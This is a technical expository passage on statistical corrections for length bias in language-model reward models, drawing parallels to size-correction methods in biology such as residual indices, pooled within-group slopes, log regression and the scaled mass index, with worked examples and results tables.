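A little algebra shows how large the bias is and what it does to a reward. Put everything in standard units, so that length and quality each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be the correlation between them. Suppose a reward model's score depends on both:

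score = b1 × length + b2 × quality

Here b1 is the length bias, and an ideal correction would subtract b1 × length. A regression of score on length alone can't isolate b1. Longer responses also differ in quality, by r on average for each unit of length, so the slope picks up both effects:

fitted slope = b1 + b2 × r

Subtracting the fitted line leaves:

residual = b2 × (quality − r × length)

The length bias b1 has disappeared, but a new dependence on length has replaced it. If r is positive, a response now loses b2 × r for every extra unit of length at equal quality. Better responses tend to be longer and so tend to pay more of this penalty, which weakens the relation between the residual and quality:

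slope of residual on quality = b2 × (1 − r²)

This is Freckleton's bias. In Ceyhan and Goad's example, group membership replaces quality and r² is 4/7, so 1 − r² is the same 43 percent.

If b1 = 0.3, b2 = 1 and r = 0.4, the fitted slope is 0.7, more than twice the true length bias. The table shows the effect on two responses, A and B.

| Response | Quality | Length | Raw score | After subtracting the true bias (0.3 × length) | Residual (raw score − 0.7 × length) |
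|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Response A is better, and the raw score ranks it first, but the residual ranks it second. A developer who trained on the residuals would teach the policy to favor the worse response because it is shorter.

The residual also does worse than the raw score across random pairs. If quality and length are normally distributed, the raw score in this example picks the better of two random responses 92 percent of the time, and the residual 87 percent. When r is 0.4, the residual beats the raw score only if b1 is above about 0.59, which means the length bias is more than half as strong as the effect of quality.

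A negative r causes the opposite error. If longer responses tend to be worse, with r = −0.3, and b1 is still 0.3, the fitted slope is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The correction then subtracts nothing, and the whole length bias remains. A score that is uncorrelated with length can therefore still be biased towards long responses.

### Residualising both sides

Residuals can give the right answer if the analyst adjusts quality for length as well as the score. According to the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, if the analyst regresses each of them on length and then regresses the score residuals on the quality residuals, the resulting coefficient equals the coefficient on quality in a multiple regression of the score on quality and length. In the example, the residual of quality is quality − r × length, and the residual of the score is b2 times that, so the last regression returns exactly b2.

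The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds that residualising the predictor is crucial, while residualising the outcome is not. An analysis that uses the residual index as its outcome residualises only the outcome, so it omits the crucial step. The kangaroo rat study avoids this problem because its models use body condition to predict behaviour, which makes the residualised variable a predictor. The models also include foot length.

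Even the full procedure needs a small correction to its standard errors. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) gives the exact correction, which accounts for the degrees of freedom used in the first two regressions. With 20 animals and one covariate, uncorrected standard errors are about 5 percent too small.

The theorem doesn't help a developer correct a reward, because the predictor that needs residualising is quality. A developer who could measure the quality of every response would have little need for a reward model. Freckleton's remedy of multiple regression fails for the same reason.

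Adding other measured features to the regression keeps their effects out of the length coefficient, but the coefficient still includes any aspect of quality that none of them captures. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write length correction in this more general form. They regress the reward on several features of a response, such as length, sycophancy and expressed confidence, and subtract only the part attributed to length.

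### Post-hoc reward calibration

Since quality is missing from the data, any method that estimates length bias from scores alone has to assume something about how quality varies with length. Huang and colleagues state their assumption openly. They begin by splitting the reward into two parts:

reward = calibrated reward + bias(length)

The bias may be any smooth function of length in characters, and a LOWESS curve estimates it. The curve is made up of short regression lines, each fitted to the responses closest in length, by default a third of the data set. The method then repeats the fit three times, each time giving less weight to responses far from the curve, so that a few extreme rewards can't distort it.

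To compare two responses, the method subtracts the difference in curve height from the difference in reward. Suppose the curve's height is 1.2 at 600 characters and 2.0 at 2,400. If the longer response originally led by 1.4 points, its lead would shrink to 0.6, and its predicted chance of being better would fall from 80 to 65 percent.

Two technical assumptions are that the data contain enough responses of every length and that the bias changes slowly with length. The assumption that matters here is that the true difference in quality averages zero at every pair of lengths. For example, 2,400-character responses must be neither better nor worse, on average, than the 600-character responses they are compared with.

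In the linear model above, the average true difference between responses of lengths L1 and L2 is b2 × r × (L1 − L2). Huang and colleagues assume that this difference is zero for every pair of lengths, which requires r to be zero. This is exactly the condition under which the fitted slope equals b1 and the residual equals b2 × quality, with no shrinkage and no new penalty on length. Fitting a flexible curve still requires this assumption, because the curve's height at each length is the bias plus the average quality of responses of that length, and the method subtracts both.

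Other methods make the same assumption without fitting a curve. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) describes one for evaluating trained models. The method standardises reward and length within each prompt, fits a straight line for each model, and subtracts the part of the reward predicted from length. The corrected reward therefore has no linear correlation with length, whatever the relation between length and quality. If a model writes longer answers only where the extra detail helps, the method treats the resulting increase in reward as bias.

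### What the calibration tests found

Huang and colleagues tested their method on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model's score is its accuracy at picking the better one, averaged over four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). They used 33 reward models from the public leaderboard of August 2024. They highlight a mean gain of 3.11 points, which came from applying a fixed length penalty and then the local regression. The regression alone gained 2.93 points and the penalty alone gained 2.18.

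In principle, the combination should do no better than the regression alone. Local straight-line fits reproduce any straight line exactly, so they would undo the penalty. The extra 0.18 points probably come from an implementation detail. The regression made five of the 33 models worse, none by much more than a point.

The method reduced the average strength of the rank correlation between reward and length across the reward models from 0.29 to 0.02. However, *One Bias After Another* (2026) later re-tested the method and found that it can leave or overcorrect length dependence among answers to the same prompt.

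But RewardBench does not satisfy the assumption. The shorter response is the correct one 60 percent of the time, and 90 percent in the hard chat category, so r is negative. A correction that pushes a reward model towards short responses will raise its accuracy on RewardBench even if the correction is too strong for ordinary use.

Huang and colleagues recognise this and multiply the curve by an adjustable constant before subtracting it. The best average gain, 3.14 points, came with a constant of 1.4. According to the algebra, the constant should be above 1, because a negative r makes the fitted slope smaller than the true bias. If the linear model held, a constant of 1.4 would mean that the curve captured about 70 percent of the bias. That estimate is rough, because constants from 1.1 to 1.5 all produced gains between 3.0 and 3.14 points.

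In another test, eight reward models scored the answers of 184 language models to 805 instructions. Huang and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. Correcting for length with local regression brought the ranking closer to the August 2024 votes for six reward models and moved it further away for two. Agreement with a length-adjusted version of the same leaderboard rose for all eight, which is less surprising because both rankings were then adjusted for length.

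For the preference-training test, the researchers took five responses from a language model to each of about 60,000 prompts and scored them. They paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval for two language models, each trained with two reward models.

| Language model and reward model | Before DPO | Original reward | Fixed penalty | Local regression |
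|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 23.9 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 23.9 | 41.0 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 47.0 | 62.8 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 47.0 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 |

Local regression scored highest in all four cases, seven to ten points above the original reward. A measure that removes the advantage of length naturally favours a reward that does the same, so the study's eight other benchmarks, which test knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, are a useful check. DPO lowered the average score on them every time, but by less with the calibrated reward. For Gemma with FsfairX, the average fell from 63.7 to 58.9 with the original reward and to 60.8 with the calibrated one.

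The fixed length penalty achieved much of the improvement in win rate. For Llama with FsfairX, it achieved 8.2 of the 9.6 points, so most of the benefit in that case came from penalizing length at all rather than from estimating well how reward varies with length.

### What more data can repair

Several of García-Berthou's objections matter little for reward models. With 300,000 scored responses, an error of one or two in the degrees of freedom changes a standard error by a few parts in a million. The dependence created by residuals summing to zero is just as negligible. A developer who uses residuals as rewards runs no significance test on them, so Maxwell and colleagues' false-positive rates don't apply. Those rates would apply if a researcher tested whether two models differ in average corrected reward.

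More data doesn't fix the slope, because the fitted slope converges to b1 + b2 × r as the sample grows. A developer with 300,000 responses therefore gets a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. More data also doesn't remove the assumption of parallel lines, since a single curve can fit every kind of response only if length has the same effect on all of them.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a case where both problems are large and the researchers could measure quality. They wanted to train with rewards from a critic, a model that predicts whether an attempt at a problem will succeed. On 16,384 attempts with checkable answers, the critic's average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth to 0.13 for attempts that reached the length limit. Accuracy fell almost in parallel, from 0.92 to 0.14, so the critic was mostly right to score longer attempts lower. Anyone who fitted a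 curve to the scores alone would have treated the whole drop as bias.

The researchers instead estimated the trend separately among correct and incorrect attempts. Among correct ones, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.61 before the limit, and among incorrect ones from 0.37 to 0.17. This remaining trend is the length bias, which here favours short answers. They subtracted it as a single curve, which preserved the gap between correct and incorrect attempts. The procedure follows the logic of ANCOVA, with correctness as the grouping variable.

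The correction still lowered the chance that a correct attempt outscores an incorrect one, over all problems, from 0.959 to 0.941. It also left the score correlated with length, as one would expect when a single curve is used for two groups with different slopes. The correlation went from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct attempts and from −0.32 to +0.22 among incorrect ones.

### A fixed penalty per unit of length

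In the linear model, a fixed penalty of a per unit of length gives:

score − a × length = (b1 − a) × length + b2 × quality

The correlation r doesn't appear in this formula, so a fixed penalty is correct when a equals b1, however closely length and quality are related. The residual index is the special case in which a is estimated from the data and equals b1 + b2 × r. In the example with responses A and B, any penalty below about 0.57 ranks the better response higher, but the fitted slope of 0.7 reverses the order.

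The length penalty, a, is hard to choose because the right value depends on the scale of a reward model's scores as well as on the model's bias. Huang and colleagues applied the same penalty, 0.001 points per character, to all their reward models and compared the resulting rankings of language models with the length-controlled AlpacaEval leaderboard. The rank correlation stayed at 0.87 for Eurus-RM-7b but dropped from 0.89 to 0.72 for internlm2-7b-reward. Local regression raised the correlations to 0.91 and 0.93, respectively, because it adapts to each model's scale.

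The same penalty also has more influence where responses differ more in length. Most RewardBench pairs differ by fewer than 600 characters, less than most AlpacaEval pairs, so the penalty changes the gap between their rewards by less than 0.6 points. On RewardBench, the penalty lowered the average strength of the correlation between reward and length only from 0.29 to 0.21, partly because some reward models already scored shorter responses higher, and the penalty strengthened that tendency.

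Even a penalty that controls length as intended can have side effects that a statistical model of only length and quality leaves out. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from its reward. The penalties shortened the responses but also made the model express more confidence in its answers, while its accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions and stayed the same on multiple-choice questions. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the reward model alone can't explain the changes.

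## Should the slope come from within groups or from all the data?

Huang and colleagues use a local regression that fits one curve to the responses to all prompts. Ecologists often do the same when they compute a residual index for animals from several groups. In both cases, the analyst assumes that a difference in size or length means the same thing between groups as within them. That assumption is often wrong in biology, and it is often wrong for prompts too.

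### Levels of allometry

Biologists distinguish three relationships between antelopes' horn length and body size. Ontogenetic allometry is the relationship within an individual as it grows, static allometry is the relationship among adults of one species, and evolutionary allometry is the relationship among the averages of different species. *Variation in the ontogenetic allometry of horn length in bovids* (2020) explains that the evolutionary pattern emerges from the ontogenetic one, because a species' average horn length and body size are products of growth. The slopes can still differ, since species vary in how steeply a trait rises during growth as well as in how large they become.

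Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, estimated two of these slopes for brain mass, using 376 vertebrate species with at least ten measured individuals each. On logarithmic scales, the slope of brain mass against body mass was 0.41 within species and 0.59 across species. The within-species slope also tended to be lower in larger-bodied species.

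Suppose one adult weighs twice as much as another of the same species. The within-species slope predicts that its brain is 33 percent heavier, and the across-species slope predicts 51 percent. If a biologist corrected both animals with the across-species slope, the larger one would appear to have a brain 12 percent too small for its body, although it is typical of its species.

A regression that ignores species gives a mixture of the two slopes. For a straight line fitted by least squares, the mixture is:

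pooled slope = w × within-group slope + (1 − w) × between-group slope

Here w is the share of the variation in size that lies within groups. It equals the sum of individuals' squared distances from their own group's mean size, divided by the sum of their squared distances from the overall mean. If groups differ greatly in average size, w is small and the pooled slope is close to the between-group slope. In Ceyhan and Goad's simulation, w was 3/7, which is the 43 percent of the true group difference that survived in the residuals.

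An analyst can separate the levels only if they know which group each individual belongs to. Klingenberg warns that if the causes of size variation are unknown, their effects will be confounded to some extent.

### When groups have different slopes

The formula uses a single within-group slope. If the groups have different slopes, this slope is their average, with more weight on groups whose members vary more in size. Glazier reports exponents for basal metabolic rate that range from 0.549 to 0.808 across three orders of small mammals (bats, rodents, and shrews and their relatives). A tenfold increase in mass therefore goes with a metabolic rate 3.5 times as high in the order with the lowest exponent and 6.4 times as high in the order with the highest.

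Temperature can change the slope too. In various cold-blooded animals, warming raises the resting metabolic rate of small individuals proportionally more than that of large ones. Suppose that warming quadruples the rate of a 1-gram animal and lowers the exponent from 0.8 to 0.6. A 100-gram animal's rate would then rise by only about 60 percent, and a 1,000-gram animal's would hardly change, so no single number would describe the effect of warming at every size.

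A researcher can add an interaction term to the regression, which gives each temperature its own slope. Glazier objects that the term identifies the problem without removing it, because the effect of size is still entangled with that of temperature. The objection is fair if the researcher wants one size-free value for each animal. But a researcher who wants to know how much warming matters at 100 grams can estimate that from the model with the interaction.

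The effect of temperature on the metabolic slope may itself depend on other conditions. In a freshwater amphipod, a small crustacean, the effect reverses when predatory fish are present.

### Common slopes and narrow size ranges

Pooled within-group regression is the usual way to keep between-group differences out of the slope. The analyst subtracts each group's averages from its members' sizes and trait values, then fits one line to the centred data. This gives the same common slope that ANCOVA estimates.

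This method assumes that all groups share the same slope, but a significance test is a poor way to check that assumption. Klingenberg points out that with enough data, even a trivial difference in slopes becomes statistically significant, so a researcher with a large data set would have to give up an analysis that a researcher with a small one could use. He recommends judging instead whether the slopes are similar enough for a single compromise slope to make sense.

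The compromise isn't always possible. *The differentiated impacts and constraints of allometry, phylogeny, and environment* (2025), a study of ruminants' ankle bones, used a common slope because size differed systematically between branches of the family tree. But chevrotains and their relatives had a clearly different slope from the other ruminants, so it applied the correction only to the others.

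Assuming a common slope can also hide real differences. *Convergent mosaic brain evolution* (2022) looked for groups of ray-finned fishes whose brains had evolved a different relationship to body size. It found several when slopes could vary, but no reliable ones when it forced all groups to share the same slope.

Comparing only animals of nearly equal size avoids the need for a slope, but it shrinks the sample, and the conclusion may not hold at other sizes. Glazier describes a comparison of amphipods from springs with and without predatory fish. Among large individuals of equal mass, those living with fish had smaller gills, but among small individuals there was no significant difference. A study of either size class alone would have given a misleading general answer. The Johnson–Neyman technique partly solves this problem by fitting separate slopes and then calculating the range of sizes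 over which the groups differ significantly.

Slopes are hard to estimate from a narrow range of sizes, so a researcher who needs a slope should include the smallest and largest specimens available.

Finally, a biologist can fit a separate line to each group and take residuals from it. Each group's residuals then average zero, so they can't be used to compare the groups. This often makes the method useless to a biologist. It matters much less to a developer correcting rewards, because the groups are prompts and the developer rarely needs to know whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another.

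### Prompts as groups

Hard prompts tend to draw longer answers than easy ones, and they may also draw higher or lower scores. A slope fitted to all responses picks up this difference between prompts. In the simplest example, two prompts have two responses each:

| Prompt | Length in tokens | Score | Score after subtracting the pooled slope × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 0.06 |
| A | 200 | 1 | −0.88 |
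| B | 500 | 5 | 0.29 |
| B | 600 | 5 | −0.65 |

Within each prompt, the reward model's score does not depend on length, so the within-prompt slope is 0. Between prompts, the average score rises by 4 points over 400 tokens, a slope of 0.01. Only 1/17 of the variation in length lies within prompts, so the pooled slope is 16/17 × 0.01, or about 0.0094 per token.

The pooled correction subtracts an extra 0.94 points from the longer response to each prompt, although the reward model had no length bias among responses to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this lowers the longer response's predicted chance of being preferred from 50 to 28 percent. Yet the corrected scores have no correlation with length across all four responses, so a check on the pooled data would suggest that the correction had fully removed the length bias.

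The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores makes the problem worse. If the two responses to prompt B scored 1 instead of 5, the model would make the same predictions within each prompt, but the pooled slope would be 0. If they scored −3, the pooled slope would be −0.0094, and the correction would favour the longer responses. A penalty estimated from pooled scores therefore depends on the constant, unlike a fixed length penalty.

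Biologists don't have this extra problem with brain or metabolic data. A difference in average brain mass between two species is real, even if it is the wrong basis for comparing two members of one species.

### Post-hoc calibration within prompts

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether this happens with the local regression of Huang and colleagues. They used an older reward model from OpenAssistant and four stronger ones, a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI and three from the Skywork series. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, generated 64 responses to each prompt. The prompts were general instructions from AlpacaEval and school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

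The researchers fitted the correction on some of the prompts and tested it on others (512 from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K). For each test prompt, they used best-of-N selection, which keeps the response with the highest reward and so compares only responses to the same prompt.

On AlpacaEval, calibration worked well by the pooled measure. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. The table shows the average within-prompt correlation before and after calibration. The length-adjusted win rate compares the responses selected after calibration with those selected before it, so 50 percent means no change in quality.

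| Reward model | AlpacaEval: correlation within prompts | AlpacaEval: win rate | GSM8K: correlation within prompts | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.168 → +0.048 | 50.4% | +0.297 → +0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | +0.030 → +0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | +0.022 → +0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
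| Skywork Qwen3-8B | +0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → +0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork Qwen3-0.6B | +0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → +0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

After calibration, all four stronger models had a negative correlation with length within prompts on AlpacaEval, and for three of them it was stronger than before. On GSM8K, all five models had a positive correlation after calibration. The four stronger models had originally scored answers to these problems almost independently of length, and calibration made them tend to score longer answers higher.

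The formula for the pooled slope may explain why the errors go in opposite directions, although Lamparth and colleagues don't test this. On AlpacaEval, instructions that get long answers probably also get higher scores, which would make the pooled slope too steep. On GSM8K, hard problems probably get long answers that are often wrong. The pooled slope would then be negative, and subtracting a negative slope rewards length.

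The effects on quality were mostly small. Two AlpacaEval win rates were significantly below 50 percent and two were significantly above it, but none was more than 1.8 points away. Mean accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.1 to 61.2 percent, mainly because of a 3.6-point drop for the Allen Institute's model. The test used only one small model to write the responses, and it used the standard correction strength rather than one tuned to each reward model. It clearly shows that calibration can leave or create length bias within prompts, but it is weaker evidence that this bias seriously harms the selected answers.

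### The prompt-centred slope

Lamparth and colleagues propose estimating the slope from scores and lengths centred on each prompt:

centred score = score − average score for the prompt

centred length = length − average length for the prompt

To estimate the slope within prompts, each reward and each length is first centred by subtracting the average for its prompt. The centred rewards are then regressed on the centred lengths across all prompts, and the resulting slope times length is subtracted from each reward. In the example with prompts A and B, the centred rewards are all 0, so the slope is 0 and the correction changes nothing. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes the prompt's average by the same amount, so centring removes the constant.

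This is pooled within-group regression with prompts as the groups. After estimating a common slope, a biologist must decide whether to remove size differences between groups as well as within them, because that affects how the groups compare. The equivalent choice doesn't matter to a developer, who can multiply the slope by either length or length centred within each prompt, because the two versions differ only by a constant for each prompt and lead to the same policy.

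The re-test didn't include a correction based on this slope, but it did include one from *One Bias After Another* that also learns from comparisons within prompts. That method finds the average difference between the reward model's internal activations on long and short responses to the same prompt, then removes that direction from the activations before the model computes a score. On AlpacaEval, it moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five reward models, and the win rate rose above 50 percent for four of them (51.5 to 54.4 percent). For the Allen Institute's model, the win rate fell to 46.2 percent, worse than with calibration. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 3.6 points for the OpenAssistant model and barely changed for the others.

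Daniel Fein is an author of both the re-test and the method that did better in it, so an independent comparison would be useful. The two methods also differ in that one adjusts scores and the other alters the model's internal activity, so the better results can't be credited to within-prompt estimation alone.

A correction learned within prompts may also seem to fail when the data are pooled. *One Bias After Another* applied its method to an Allen Institute reward model on RewardBench2, a newer benchmark, and the overall rank correlation between reward and length rose from 0.369 to 0.441. We can't tell from the pooled correlation alone whether the method failed to transfer to the new prompts. The model may instead have slightly favoured short answers within prompts, as it did on AlpacaEval, and removing this preference may have strengthened the overall correlation.

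Centring corrects only for differences between prompts. If better responses to the same prompt tend to be longer, the centred slope still includes part of the effect of quality, as a pooled slope does.

The reverse problem can arise when researchers group responses by quality but not by prompt. *Unlocking the Critic* estimated its length trend separately among correct and incorrect attempts, but each class contained attempts at both easy and hard problems. A critic that predicts success should give lower scores on hard problems, where attempts are probably longer. Part of the trend removed as length bias may therefore have been information about difficulty. This wouldn't matter for choosing between attempts at one problem if the trend within each problem matched the pooled trend, but the pooled estimate can't show whether it does.

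### A different slope for each prompt

The centred slope is an average over prompts, so using it for every prompt assumes that the slope is the same for all of them, just as using a common slope in biology assumes that it is the same in every group. A length penalty that suits requests for the name of a capital city may be too harsh for requests to explain how a bill becomes law.

Estimating a separate slope for each prompt would avoid the assumption, but it takes a lot of data. With 64 responses to a prompt, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.13 between length and an unrelated score. The average strength of the within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval, before any correction, was 0.10. Developers usually generate only a handful of responses per prompt in training, so the estimate would be mostly noise.

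A model can instead learn to predict the slope from the text of the prompt. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, do this with adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM). Their reward model has three output layers, or heads, on top of one language model. A quality head and a length head each score the response, and a third head reads only the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

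reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

Training fits the combined reward to human preferences. It also pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's as high as possible. Another loss term keeps the weights of the two heads that produce these scores at right angles, which discourages them from using the same information. The extra heads add 0.75 percent to the time needed to compute a reward.

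Bu and colleagues trained the model on WebGPT, starting from Vicuna-7B, and compared it with an uncorrected reward model and two uniform corrections. One balances the training data by length, as Singhal and colleagues did. The other, Odin, also separates quality from length but scores responses by quality alone. Bu and colleagues split the test data into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers.

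| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Odin | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both uniform corrections lowered accuracy by three to four points, while ALBM raised it by one. However, the labels on the last two columns overstate what the split shows, because the split depends on which answer won rather than on an independent judgment of whether the question called for detail. If the length-sensitive pairs are those in which the longer answer won, any model that favours long answers will do well on them and badly on the others.

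On that reading, the table shows another pooled measure that misses a preference within prompts. ALBM's overall correlation with length is almost zero, but it makes more errors on length-neutral pairs than on length-sensitive ones. It still favours the longer of two answers, though much less than the uncorrected model does.

Bu and colleagues ran a better test of adaptation, using posts from four forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They lengthened the preferred answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. The change was large in every forum for the uncorrected model and small for Odin. For ALBM, the change varied between forums and followed the correlation between length and human ratings more closely.

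The researchers also trained policies with each reward model, and GPT-4o compared these policies' answers with those of the policy trained on uncorrected rewards. Ties make up the rest of each comparison.

| Reward model used in training | Average answer length | All prompts: wins and losses | Length-sensitive prompts: wins and losses | Length-neutral prompts: wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
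| Balanced data | 125 | 25% and 45% | 20% and 56% | 30% and 34% |
| Odin | 206 | 28% and 31% | 26% and 40% | 30% and 22% |
| ALBM | 228 | 37% and 28% | 40% and 30% | 34% and 26% |

The policy trained on uncorrected rewards averaged 261 tokens, so a judge's preference for long answers can't explain why ALBM beat it. On length-neutral prompts, ALBM and Odin both had an eight-point margin. ALBM's advantage over Odin came from length-sensitive prompts, where a uniform correction should do the most damage.

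These results come from one data set with unusually strong length bias, and Bu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that other models and data sets don't always show the problem. The prompt head learns from the same human choices as the rest of the reward model. If people prefer long answers to legal questions because such answers look thorough, the head will learn to reward length there even if the extra text isn't useful, because preference data alone can't show whether people are right to favour length.

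## What shape of curve should be removed, and how should it be fitted?

After deciding which data to estimate the slope from, an analyst must still choose what kind of curve to fit and which errors the fit should keep small. Biologists usually take logarithms of size and trait, fit a straight line, and convert the line back into a power law. Fitting the same power law to the same animals in other ways can give a very different exponent.

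### The dispute over logarithms

In 2008, Packard and Boardman, who had earlier objected to ratios, began criticizing the practice of fitting lines to logarithms. With various colleagues, they argued that these lines describe large animals inaccurately.

Least squares finds the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors, and taking logs changes which errors count as large. Suppose a curve predicts 1 watt for a small animal that uses 1.1 watts, and 1,000 watts for a large animal that uses 1,100. On a log scale the two errors are equal. In watts, the second error is 1,000 times as large and its square is a million times as large, so a curve fitted in watts follows the large animals closely and is barely affected by the small ones.

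The main test case is a dataset of basal metabolic rates for 626 mammal species, from a 2.4-gram shrew to a 3,672-kilogram elephant, grouped into 52 size classes. *On the use of log-transformation vs. nonlinear regression* (Xiao, White and colleagues, 2011) compares two analyses of it. Fitting a line to the logs of mass and metabolic rate gives an exponent of 0.74, close to the traditional 3/4, while fitting a power law directly to the rates in watts gives 0.91.

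Packard and a colleague fitted the curve directly and found that the log-fitted curve seriously underestimated the elephant's metabolic rate. The elephant was nearly ten times as heavy as the next heaviest animal, and they removed it as an outlier. The log-fitted exponent then hardly changed (0.73) while the direct one fell to 0.69, so the elephant had caused most of the disagreement about the exponent.

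The two curves are still inaccurate at different body sizes. For a 400-kilogram mammal, the log-fitted curve predicts about 230 watts and the directly fitted one about 270, which is closer to the data. For a 1-kilogram mammal, they predict 2.9 and 4.5 watts, and the log-fitted curve is closer. This is partly because the points don't lie on a straight line even after taking logs. Separate log fits give an exponent of 0.68 for mammals below 260 grams and 0.80 for those above.

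### Additive and multiplicative errors

Defenders of logarithms replied that the right method depends on how animals scatter around the curve. If the error is additive (trait = a × size^b + ε), the metabolic rates of a shrew and an elephant typically miss the curve by the same number of watts. If it is multiplicative, as in Nevill and Holder's power law, they typically miss it by the same percentage. Fitting the curve directly assumes additive error with equal spread at every size, while fitting a straight line to logs assumes multiplicative error. Kerkhoff and Enquist (2009), in *Multiplicative by nature*, argued that multiplicative error is the better general assumption for allometry. It's hard to disagree for metabolic rate, since an elephant could fall 50 watts below the curve, but a shrew that did so would have a negative metabolic rate.

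Xiao and colleagues tested both methods on simulated data and found that each generally did better when its own assumption held. With the wrong method, a 95 percent confidence interval could contain the true value as rarely as 20 percent of the time. In 471 published data sets, multiplicative error fitted better in 69 percent, additive error fitted better in 17 percent, and neither fitted clearly better in the rest. For the mammals, multiplicative error fitted better by 306 points of AICc, a measure of fit on which a difference of 2 usually counts as meaningful.

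The choice between additive and multiplicative error can change a biological conclusion. Ballantyne (2013), in *Evaluating model fit to determine if logarithmic transformations are necessary in allometry*, fitted both models to the metabolic rates of mustelids, the family that includes weasels and otters. The exponent was 1.49 with additive error and 0.74 with multiplicative error, and the multiplicative model fitted much better. Mascaro, Litton and colleagues (2011), in *Minimizing bias in biomass allometry*, found that models with additive error can bias estimates of the biomass of young forests by up to 100 percent.

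Packard (2014), in *On the use of log-transformation versus nonlinear regression*, replied that Xiao and colleagues had compared too few models. Their two models differed both in the shape of the error distribution and in whether the spread grows with size, so the log model might have fit better only because it lets the spread grow. Packard re-examined four of the 471 data sets with nine candidate models. In one, 27 of the 29 points fell within a narrow range of small sizes and the other two were at large sizes. The log model fit best by a wide margin, but no curve through those points deserved much trust. In another, a model with normal errors and growing spread fit better than the log model, but both gave the same curve to three decimal places.

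These four cases show that a comparison between two curves can favor one even when neither describes the data. That applies to the mammals too, because the lead of 306 points doesn't show whether a single power law is right. Four chosen cases can't show how often such problems occur, and they don't justify the direct fit with constant spread.

### Converting back from logs

Both sides also accept that a curve fitted to logs and converted back underestimates the mean, because it estimates the rate of a typical animal instead. If two animals of the same size use 50 and 200 watts, the average of their logs is the log of 100, but their mean rate is 125 watts. The curve would give 100 watts, which is 20 percent too low.

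If the errors on the natural-log scale are normal with variance σ², the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the curve converted back from logs. In Ballantyne's mustelids σ² is 0.164, so the mean is about 8.5 percent above the curve. The correction matters to anyone who adds up predictions, as foresters do. It matters less for comparing animals, because if the scatter is equal at every size, the factor is the same for all of them and cancels.

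### When the size measurement contains error

Ordinary least squares treats the covariate as exact and puts all the scatter in the trait. If a biologist measures size with random error, the recorded sizes are more spread out than the real ones, but the trait doesn't follow the extra spread. The fitted line comes out too flat:

fitted slope = true slope × reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance in recorded size that reflects real differences. With a true slope of 3 and a reliability of 0.8, the fitted slope is 2.4. Subtracting the fitted line leaves a slope of 0.6, so large animals still score higher.

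Many biologists instead use reduced major axis regression, also called standardised major axis (SMA) regression. Its slope is the standard deviation of the trait divided by that of size. This equals the least-squares slope divided by the correlation, so it is always at least as steep as the least-squares slope. The method recovers the true slope only when random scatter makes up the same share of the variance in both variables. If scatter makes up a larger share in the trait than in size, the line is too steep and overcorrects large animals.

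### The scaled mass index

Peig and Green (2009), in *New perspectives for estimating body condition from mass/length data*, proposed an index based on this line as an alternative to the residuals ecologists used for body condition. It estimates what an animal would weigh if it had the average body length:

scaled mass = M × (L0 / L)^b

M and L are the animal's mass and length, L0 is the average length, and b is the SMA slope of log mass on log length. The formula is a power ratio multiplied by a constant that keeps the result in grams.

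*Supplementary feeding increases nestling feather corticosterone early in the breeding season*, a study of house sparrows, measured size by the length of the tarsus, a leg bone. The average tarsus length was 20.2 mm, the slope of log mass against log tarsus was 2.95, and the correlation between the two logs was 0.78. Ordinary least squares would therefore have given a slope of 2.95 × 0.78 = 2.30. The table applies both slopes to two invented sparrows.

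| Sparrow | Mass | Tarsus | Scaled mass, b = 2.95 | Same formula, b = 2.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 g | 19.0 mm | 26.4 g | 25.3 g |
| B | 26 g | 21.0 mm | 23.2 g | 23.8 g |

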